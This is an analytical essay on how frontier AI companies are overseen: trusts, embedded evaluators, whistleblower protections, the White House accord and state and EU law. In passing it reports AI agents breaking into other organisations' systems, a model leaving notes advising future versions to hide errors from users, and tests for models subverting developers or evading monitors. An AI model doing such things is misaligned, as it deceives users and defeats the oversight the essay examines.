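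Nobody had the job of holding Anthropic to its promise if it later changed its mind. Under an earlier version of the policy, the board could approve changes after consulting the trust, so the people who had made the promise could release themselves from it. No trustee is publicly known to have objected. The trust's remedy would have been to replace directors, which is such a drastic response to a policy change that it is hard to threaten.

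Anthropic still announced a training delay in November 2026, after it had dropped the pledge. But its leaders now choose when to pause and for how long, and they could choose differently if competition changed.

### The comparison with Ben & Jerry's

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben and Jerry's Risk*, a paper on OpenAI and Anthropic, is named after the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the agreement created an independent board to protect the brand's social mission. Unilever could not simply dismiss this board, even though it owned the company. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, and several American states sold investments in Unilever in response. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to a local company so that sales could continue, and the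 independent board sued Unilever.

The comparison suggests that a guardian of a company's mission can fail in two opposite ways. It may do too little because its members like the managers, lack information or want to avoid a fight. It may also do too much, because members who lose nothing themselves can damage the business for a cause that few others regard as part of its mission. Giving the guardian more power makes the first failure less likely and the second more likely.

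Fortune reports that the paper presents Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's, but not as a resolution of the underlying tension. The deciding difference is that Anthropic's investors can end the arrangement by a supermajority vote, which would give them a way out if the trust did something ruinous.

The record at OpenAI and Anthropic contains more signs of guardians doing too little than too much. OpenAI's agents misbehaved for weeks in 2026 without any public sign that the foundation intervened, and Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise without a public objection from its trust. This evidence is weak, because both bodies may have argued forcefully in private or had good reasons to agree with management. The dismissal of Altman is the one plausible example of a guardian doing too much, but that depends on whether the directors were right about him, which the published evidence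 does not settle.

The two kinds of failure also harm different people. If the board of Ben & Jerry's does too little, the company runs a weaker social campaign, but an AI company's guardian that does too little could allow a catastrophe that mostly harms people outside the company. The company's investors would bear much of the loss from a mistaken halt but only a small part of the harm from a disaster, so they would tend to override the guardian too readily.

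A simple example shows what an override can do. Suppose that a guardian reviews 100 releases, of which 20 are dangerous. It correctly stops 12 of the dangerous ones and wrongly stops 8 of the 80 safe ones. Investors then reverse half of all its stops, without knowing any more about safety than the guardian did:

| | Without the override | With the override |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe releases wrongly stopped | 8 | 4 |
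| Dangerous releases that go ahead | 8 | 14 |

The override lets through four safe releases and six dangerous ones that the guardian would have stopped. It does more good than harm only if stopping a safe release is more than one and a half times as bad as allowing a dangerous one. The result would be different if the investors could recognise the guardian's mistakes, or if the guardian stopped safe releases much more often. Whoever holds the override therefore needs better evidence than the guardian has, or at least different evidence, and investors rarely have either.

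Anthropic's structure has also moved away from the one the paper praised. Fortune described the investors' kill switch in June 2026, on the day Anthropic confidentially filed for its share sale, and that first draft had no founder share. If the founders and employees can now overrule the trust, the override belongs to insiders, who have better information than investors. That is an improvement by the standard of the example, but insiders are also the people most likely to believe that their own model is safe.

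### Founder control at other companies

Other frontier developers do not have a comparable trust or foundation. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg holds about 60% of the votes through special shares, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. In October 2026 Meta announced that it would issue non-voting shares, which would help preserve his control, and a shareholder challenged the plan in a Delaware court. Elon Musk's voting power at SpaceX extends to xAI, which SpaceX now owns, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO*. Google develops its AI inside Alphabet, an ordinary company whose board has the usual duties to shareholders, although the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold slightly more than half of the votes. Anthropic's founders at least have to persuade one another, and its trust can choose most of the board. A Meta director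 who wanted to halt a model against Zuckerberg's wishes could lose the seat, because Zuckerberg's votes decide who sits on the board.

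## Outside evaluators, independent boards and employees who report problems

Directors and trustees usually learn about a model from the people who built it. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with nearly the same access as an employee. These evaluators can read evidence that would be dangerous to publish and tell everyone else what they concluded.

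### How to check secret work without publishing it

Financial auditors read contracts and ledgers that shareholders never see, then publish an opinion on whether the company's accounts are fair. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes similar audits of AI developers' claims about safety and security, with four levels of assurance that range from a time-limited audit of a system to continuous checks that would still work if the company were trying to deceive the auditor. It also argues that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries.

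METR's reviews of Anthropic's safety reports are an early version of the method. For a 2025 review, Anthropic supplied internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees, and METR (2025) tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on this material. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model, and METR objected to its sample size and question wording, among other things. Readers can follow that objection without seeing the survey, but they have to trust METR's account of what it contained.

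The finding also came late. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, but not Anthropic's newer Claude Mythos Preview.

An outside body may hold any of four powers over a company:

- to see the evidence, including evidence the company would rather keep to itself
- to publish its findings without the company's approval
- to be answered, which means that the company must respond in public and give reasons
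- to stop a training run, an internal use or a release

METR could see and publish information in May because Anthropic had agreed to it. A body that can do only those two things is a weak forum in Bovens's sense, though bad publicity can still hurt a company.

### METR at Anthropic

Dario Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in a September 2026 essay, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too. Altman spoke of "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Both companies then bargained hard for significant control over what the evaluators could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a syndicated Reuters report. Anthropic became more open as the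 talks went on.

In October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic employees may talk to the six as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, Infobae reports. The six cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about the company's risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two defined beforehand.

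METR can also state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content. This makes the ban on vetoes much harder to evade. If Anthropic removed a damaging passage on a weak pretext, METR could say publicly that the redaction was unjustified, and journalists would ask Anthropic to explain it.

Excluding architecture leaves a gap, because a new design might let a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down in words, which would make misbehaviour harder to spot. METR could probably infer some of this from the model's behaviour and the monitoring records, but it could not check the design itself.

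METR's terms do not apply to Anthropic's other evaluators. The company is developing three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest tier and needs the company's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier will see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute.

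### Four assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". The assessors' terms differ. Apollo's are set out in its own announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes, and in UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. They compare with METR's terms at Anthropic as follows:

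| Term | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Four agreed claims, for specific models and periods |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | Information it cannot technically supply, or that raises security or intellectual property concerns |
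| Talking to staff | Much as a colleague would | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, though Apollo can suggest others |
| Veto over publication | None | None over Apollo's conclusions |
| Redactions | Narrow categories, fixed beforehand | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Reply to redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

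OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information or request redactions merely because the information makes the company look bad. The promise is hard to enforce, because an assessor who has not seen a file cannot tell whether the company's stated reason for withholding it is the real one.

Another rule limits what Apollo may publish from conversations. If an engineer tells the team that a manager dismissed an alarming test result, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule guards against publishing gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over whether Apollo can publish information that often exists only in people's memories. A log from the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, for example, could show that an alert had gone off,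 but perhaps not why the staff on call let the test continue.

METR's work at OpenAI is narrower than its work at Anthropic. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. It sets its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded in a footnote that the assessment would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, using models, documents and researchers that the company has approved in advance.

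Goodfire studies what happens inside a model as it works. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though it will also publish some findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks like contract work. He relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal suggests Goodfire is independent, but an assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with a company that might one day buy it.

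Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained to Boise State Public Radio that none of the assessors can read staff messages on OpenAI's Slack. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Some evidence suggests that it might. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The company escorted them on site. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report but, under their agreement, published only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose the redactions. Apollo's terms are better but still fall short of what Altman promised in September.

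### Apollo's principles

Apollo published its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* on 30 September. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) carries a summary describing a framework of "claim-based, publicly reported assessments". An assessor following this approach does not try to say whether a whole company is safe. It takes the specific claims that the company's safety case depends on, tests each one and publishes the result. At OpenAI the four claims are that

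1. training did not reward the model for subverting its developers' intentions;
2. demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour;
3. models have not attempted it during internal use; and
4. monitors would detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth, because a clean record of internal use means little if the monitors would have missed an attempt.

An assessor has to examine the training itself to check the claim about training. Apollo Research argues that tests on a finished model will not be enough to assess whether it is scheming, or covertly pursuing its own aims. Apollo therefore wants third parties to examine versions of the model saved during training, the rewards it received, and how the developer responded to warning signs. OpenAI's own findings suggest why this access is needed. UA.News reports that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions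 that advised its future versions to hide errors from users.

Claims make an assessment easier to judge, because readers can see exactly what the assessor tested. But an assessor could confirm all four claims and still miss a danger that none of them covers. Apollo has separately argued that evaluators need persistent as well as deep access, and four months at OpenAI is not persistent access. Apollo calls the pilot a first step.

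### Staff, money and consent

"Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security consultant Jacob Krell told Global Security Mag after Anthropic's announcement. He works for a company that sells security services, but simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose that a company's agents carry out a million tasks in four months, and that ten of those tasks involve serious misconduct. Six people who each read 100 records a day for 80 working days would cover 48,000, or 4.8%. If they chose records at random, their chance of finding even one of the ten would be about

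1 − (1 − 0.048)¹⁰ ≈ 0.39.

They would miss all ten about 61% of the time. A million tasks is also a low assumption, since OpenAI's review after the Medicare breach covered billions of runs.

Evaluators therefore use AI to decide what to read, although METR's experience with the Hugging Face records shows how unreliable this can be. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, points out that such tools need evaluation themselves. A good tool could raise the chance in the example from 39% to near certainty. But if all ten cases involved a kind of misconduct the tool did not recognise, it might miss them all, and hiring more people to read what it selected would not help.

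Evaluators' income is another potential weakness. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free access to models. It says it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could keep operating if it lost a company's goodwill. Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, will also evaluate Anthropic. Anthropic pays for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, which would rule out Accenture.

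Even a well-funded evaluator needs the company's permission. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the usual arrangement in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), where developers "may engage third‑party assessors at the times and depths" that they consider most useful. The report is mainly about how such assessments support a developer's own. A company can decline to renew an agreement after a harsh report, or choose a gentler assessor next time. Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 2)* (2024) reports that Deb Raji, a researcher who has audited AI systems, listed the lack of protection against retaliation among the main barriers to third-party audits.

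One partial remedy is to examine several companies together. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR gained access to the most capable internal models of four companies, wrote a private report for each, and then published a joint report. A company that withdrew from such an exercise would draw attention. But the participants kept some control over the published report because they approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

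Companies have a legitimate reason to be cautious, because every outside evaluator is another way for secrets to leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but the material METR now holds is much more valuable. Anthropic's agreement reduces the risk by walling off the six from the rest of METR's staff.

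### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks to find problems before they hurt the public. The comparison fits the daily work, since a METR researcher, like a bank examiner, can ask a follow-up question the same afternoon or notice that two departments are giving different accounts of the same event.

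Unlike METR, however, bank examiners do not depend on an agreement with the institution they examine. Banks cannot choose their examiners, negotiate what they may see or end the visit when an agreement expires. METR also has no agency behind it that could order a company to act on its findings. If its six researchers discovered halfway through a training run that a model was deceiving its developers, they could warn Anthropic and begin writing up their findings, but Anthropic would decide whether to stop the run.

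METR can publish its findings, which in one respect gives it more power than a bank examiner. American bank supervisors keep most of their findings on individual banks confidential, partly to avoid causing panic among depositors. METR has to rely on publicity for much of what supervisors achieve through legal orders.

Bank examiners can also be captured, meaning that they come to serve the interests of the bank they oversee. Those who spend years in one bank can start to see its problems as the bank does. In 2014 Carmen Segarra, who had examined Goldman Sachs for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, released secret recordings in which her colleagues seemed reluctant to challenge the bank. The New York Fed denied that it had been lenient. Regulators rotate their examiners to make capture less likely, but METR would find this hard because few people have the necessary skills and rotation would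 expose the company's secrets to more people.

It is unclear whether evaluators should have stop authority themselves. An evaluator with a veto could act on its own evidence without persuading anyone. But it would also become an unelected council, and its mistakes could make a company lose its lead. Companies would have a stronger reason to admit only lenient evaluators. Evaluation science may also not be ready to support a veto. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from test results beyond the specific settings tested. A right to a prompt written answer would be easier to justify. The company could still go ahead, but it would first have to put its reasons on record.

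### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has that right, and on some questions it can overrule the company. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, set it up to review decisions about what users may post. Yoshino and Lemos (2026), both members of the board, draw lessons from it for AI in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*. They know the board well but are not neutral judges of its success.

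Meta funds the board through an irrevocable trust, into which it paid $130 million in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. It cannot take that money back if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decide whether to add more. Meta chose the first co-chairs, then worked with them to choose other members. Founders' influence over membership is a weakness of both the board and Anthropic's trust.

Meta must follow its Oversight Board's rulings on particular posts, such as an order to restore one, unless doing so would break the law. Meta must also respond publicly to the board's recommendations about its general rules, but it does not have to adopt them. Meta did not need the board's consent to end its American fact-checking programme in January 2025, and the board could only criticise the change afterwards.

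By July 2026 the board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta adopted about 75% of the recommendations, or at least 225, in whole or in part. "In part" could cover a great deal, and a board that wants to be effective may recommend what it expects the company to accept. Even so, most advisory bodies could not show as good a record. The number of binding decisions is less impressive, at roughly one every ten days since the first rulings in January 2021, for services with billions of users.

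In 2021, the Oversight Board used its power to require a response from Facebook. The company had suspended Donald Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol. The board upheld the suspension but ruled that an indefinite penalty had no basis in Facebook's rules, and gave the company six months to choose a proper one. Facebook set the suspension at two years and published criteria for lifting it. The board left the final decision to Facebook but forced it to make one that outsiders could understand.

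Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to consider similar bodies with irrevocable funding. Members would come from around the world, serve fixed, staggered terms and be removable only for cause. The bodies would publish reasoned decisions and judge the company by standards the company could not rewrite for convenience. The company would have to respond publicly to both binding decisions and recommendations. Yoshino and Lemos criticise Anthropic's trust because it operates "in near-total opacity", its governing agreement is not public and its members' terms last only one year.

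They also cite their colleague Suzanne Nossel's criticism that Anthropic's "constitution", the document of principles that guides Claude, has no enforcement mechanism and does not recognise the rights of Claude's users. An independent board could enforce the constitution. For example, users could ask the board to rule on whether Claude had favoured Anthropic in breach of its published principles, and Anthropic would have to correct the model if it had.

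That job would resemble what Meta's board does now, comparing a particular decision with a written rule. Deciding whether a training run may continue is much less similar. A wrongly deleted post can be restored after two months, but a council that took two months to respond to stolen weights or a deceptive model would act too late. Meta's board members can also read the disputed posts themselves, while members of an AI board would depend on evaluators to explain what the evidence meant. The precedent is most useful for decisions about whom a model obeys and what it must refuse, because a company can publish those rules in advance and a lay panel can understand them.

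### Legal protection for employees

Evaluators and independent boards need someone to tell them where to look. Employees "help you find your blind spots", Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio. They can also report problems when a company has let no outsiders in, but they risk their jobs.

California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report problems. It forbids frontier developers to retaliate against employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection applies if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law uses that term only for risks such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over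 $1 billion in damage. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and keep the employee informed about their response.

If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This matters because employers hardly ever say they dismissed someone for raising safety concerns.

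SB 53's whistleblower protection does not extend to an engineer who discovers a danger but has no responsibility for managing risk, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect a report of illegal conduct. SB 53 covers reports to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate, but not reports to journalists or private evaluators such as METR. Employees could therefore have less protection if they take a concern to the outsiders best able to understand it instead of to an official without that expertise.

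At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill would cover contractors and former staff as well as current employees. It would protect reports about serious dangers even where the company had broken no law, which matters because a company can do something very dangerous with an AI model without violating any statute. The bill would also stop companies from using employment contracts to make staff give up these rights.

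### Three dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on AI safety and alignment teams. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during that investigation.

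In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. In a letter to the company's safety leadership, the three researchers warned that the dismissals were making their former colleagues afraid to speak.

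OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, printed in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, refers to a breach of trust that went beyond what their letter described. OpenAI denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns, said it agreed with the letter about preserving the ability to monitor models, and declined to discuss individual cases further. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that the company had also dismissed two researchers in 2024 over alleged leaks, but had not made clear what they were alleged to have leaked.

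Both sides could be partly right, since the researchers may have broken a rule that OpenAI enforced more strictly against them than against less critical colleagues. Settling the dispute requires knowing what they told METR, what they had permission to tell it, and whether other staff had done the same and kept their jobs. OpenAI has a fair reason not to publish its file, which may contain trade secrets and personal information. An independent investigator could read the file, interview the three researchers and METR, and publish a one- or two-page finding.

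Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to break with METR, but OpenAI signed an agreement with METR about six weeks later. SB 53 might not have helped the three even if their account is correct. Its list of protected reports does not include talking to METR, and it would cover Korbak's warnings to his own managers only if he had reasonable cause to believe there was a specific and substantial catastrophic danger. That is hard to show about a gradual loss of visibility.

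The dismissals also limit how well the new assessments can work. If an OpenAI employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before any substantive conversation. Someone who has just seen colleagues lose their jobs, apparently over contact with an evaluator, would need unusual courage to approach the team. METR proposed in October that developers let evaluators interview staff in private, which would allow employees to speak without first identifying themselves to management.

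## Government oversight, and who oversees the government

Unlike an evaluator, a government can demand evidence from an AI company and punish it for refusing. The US government has mostly chosen not to use that power on frontier developers. In the summer of 2026, several companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement about a page long.

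### The accord's four layers

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) sets out the four layers of controls that each company should have, and at every layer someone must answer to someone else.

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and should keep it from hacking other systems. The staff who run them answer to the company's managers, who can fix a failure or live with it.
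- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. It also answers to management, which pays its members and can dismiss them.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls. It reports to the company that hired it, which can hire a different one next time.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that managers act on them. If the committee does nothing, shareholders can vote its members out, but at Meta the decisive votes belong to Mark Zuckerberg.

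All of these forums are inside the company or paid by it, and no federal agency supervises them, as National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out. There is also no government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, according to Business Standard, so a company could choose a lenient auditor and an easy test.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells such audits and might benefit from stricter rules for its competitors, but the question matters, as investors learned when the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron had hidden huge debts, and it paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, for consulting as well as for checking its accounts. Congress then created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, but the accord has no equivalent for AI auditors.

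The wording also makes violations of the accord hard to prove. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States notes that the signatories only "believe" each company "should" have the four layers. A government lawyer would strike out both words, because nobody can show that a company has violated a commitment worded that way.

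Other laws could still give the accord some force. Most of the signatories are Delaware companies, whose shareholders can sue directors for ignoring serious warnings. In 2021 a Delaware court let such a case proceed against Boeing's directors over the safety of the 737 MAX, and their insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. An auditor's written report to a board committee would make it harder for directors to claim later that they had not known. However, the money in such cases goes to the company, not to the people its product harmed.

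The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, could also act against a company that falsely claimed to follow the accord. It has already opened an investigation of several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel testimony and documents (*Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy*, 2026).

On 3 December, officials and the signatories agreed on some dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. This is firmer than the original text because anyone can check whether a company has named an auditor by the deadline. But the companies will only "aim" to have a board committee meet by the end of January,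 and they write the minimum standards themselves.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who previously ran the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

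Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days from then to deliver its findings, which makes them due around 12 February 2027. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the findings will cover the risks of AI, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of overregulation. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and hacking incidents. Stan (2026) notes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the Force discussed no new laws or rules at its first meeting.

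The Force's first case concerned Anthropic, whose agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests between May and August. Clayton said the government immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations repair their systems. The Force's leaders then warned all AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", but did not explain what they would do about either. When the Force launched, The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* reported that Trump had not specified its powers.

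The Force is formally an advisory committee, not a council, but its members have considerable powers in their other jobs. Ferguson can open investigations, and Michael works for a department that can stop buying a company's products. If the four informally agreed that a model should not go ahead, its developer might well give in without an order. That would stop the model quickly but leave no formal decision for a court to review.

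Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high", because falling behind would expose the United States to adversaries. The argument is serious, since a stop that applies only to American companies does not slow anyone else. Kupor made much the same point when he told CNBC there was "no magical kill switch". But the argument includes no figure for the risk of being second, and that risk has to be weighed against the danger of being first with a system nobody controls, since the break-ins of 2026 came from American companies' own models.

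The Force's mandate is to keep America ahead and to keep AI safe, and these two jobs can conflict. The Atomic Energy Commission similarly both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that it favored promotion over safety, and in 1974 Congress split the two jobs between separate agencies. Officials who have promised the president that America will win the AI race may find it difficult to tell him in February that it should slow down.

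Some of the leaders' statements point towards firmer oversight. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton described the government as the "cop on the beat" and said it was considering mandatory incident reports. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* covers another interview, in which Kupor suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials verified compliance and took enforcement action. That would give the accord the outside forum it lacks. A lasting duty to report would probably need an act of Congress, and Representative Lori Trahan complains that Congress has not authorised the Force.

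### Laws with penalties

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, has the strongest binding powers over frontier AI. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself and appoint outside experts to help. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to add safeguards, restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market.

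American state laws rely more on disclosure. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety policies, report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office and send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The last requirement is valuable because it covers unreleased models. But the law defines critical incidents narrowly, mostly as those involving deaths, injuries or a materially greater risk of catastrophe, so a company might not have to report an intrusion like the one at Medicare.

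New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As first passed, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor and legislature replaced much of the text with language close to California's. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a blog post critical of the industry's lobbying, summarises the change as "mandatory safety duties out, transparency requirements in". The final law still requires companies to report a safety incident within 72 hours, while California usually allows 15 days.

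| | Who can demand information | Who can stop a model | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | The Commission, within the European market | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | State emergency services office, for the reports the law requires | Nobody | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | A new state office, for the reports the law requires | Nobody | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
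| White House accord | Nobody outside the company | Nobody outside the company | None |

For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the largest European fine would be $1.5 billion. New York's $3 million fine would equal about half an hour of revenue. A small fine can still matter, because a court finding that a company hid an incident would damage its reputation with customers and investors, but the amount alone would not deter a company in a close race.

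The European Commission can keep a model off the European market, but a company could keep training and using it internally in California. The Commission's strongest remedy therefore applies at release, which may come months after staff began using the model. How far the AI Act covers a model that nobody sells is disputed.

Two other California bills concern the auditors. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would let the state attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and certified companies would gain a defence against some lawsuits. A certifier could withdraw its certificate but could not stop a model. The bill would reward companies for passing instead of penalising them for carelessness, which may tempt them to look for a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let people report auditors' misconduct to that agency, which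 partly answers Desai's question.

The United States has no general federal law on frontier AI. A June 2026 executive order asks companies to give the government early access to new models, but companies can decline. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) puts the access period at up to 30 days. In the same month, Trahan and her Republican colleague Jay Obernolte circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act, and OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework built on existing state laws. *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines OpenAI's plan. The White House's national framework (2026) was still a proposal in July.

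A federal law could strengthen the state rules or override them. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but Congress can override one. If Congress did so with a weak national standard, Americans would have less protection than they have now.

### When the government is the danger

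A government strong enough to stop an AI company can also use that strength for its own purposes. In February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Pentagon moved to label the company a supply-chain risk to national security. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, trace these actions to a dispute over limits on the military's use of Claude. Anthropic had asked to exclude two uses, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

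Defenders of the Pentagon can fairly object that elected officials should decide how the armed forces fight, not Anthropic's unelected executives. But the officials who wanted unrestricted use also punished Anthropic for refusing it. A supplier's refusal gives little protection if the customer can buy from others, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other technology companies for its classified systems.

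Courts gave Anthropic a partial remedy. One permanently struck down an important designation because it violated the Constitution and the required procedures. An appeals court let a second designation stand, so the Pentagon can still remove the company's products from its systems. The June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which lasted 18 days, would have been harder to challenge in court, because Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review. Export controls are therefore the closest thing the federal government has to the power to stop a released model, and one of its least accountable powers.

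Courts work best against a government that uses AI openly on people who can afford lawyers. Anthropic could sue because it knew what had happened and could show the damage. Someone under secret AI surveillance usually doesn't know about it and can't show any damage. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance programme because the lawyers, journalists and human rights groups who brought it could not prove that the government was monitoring them.

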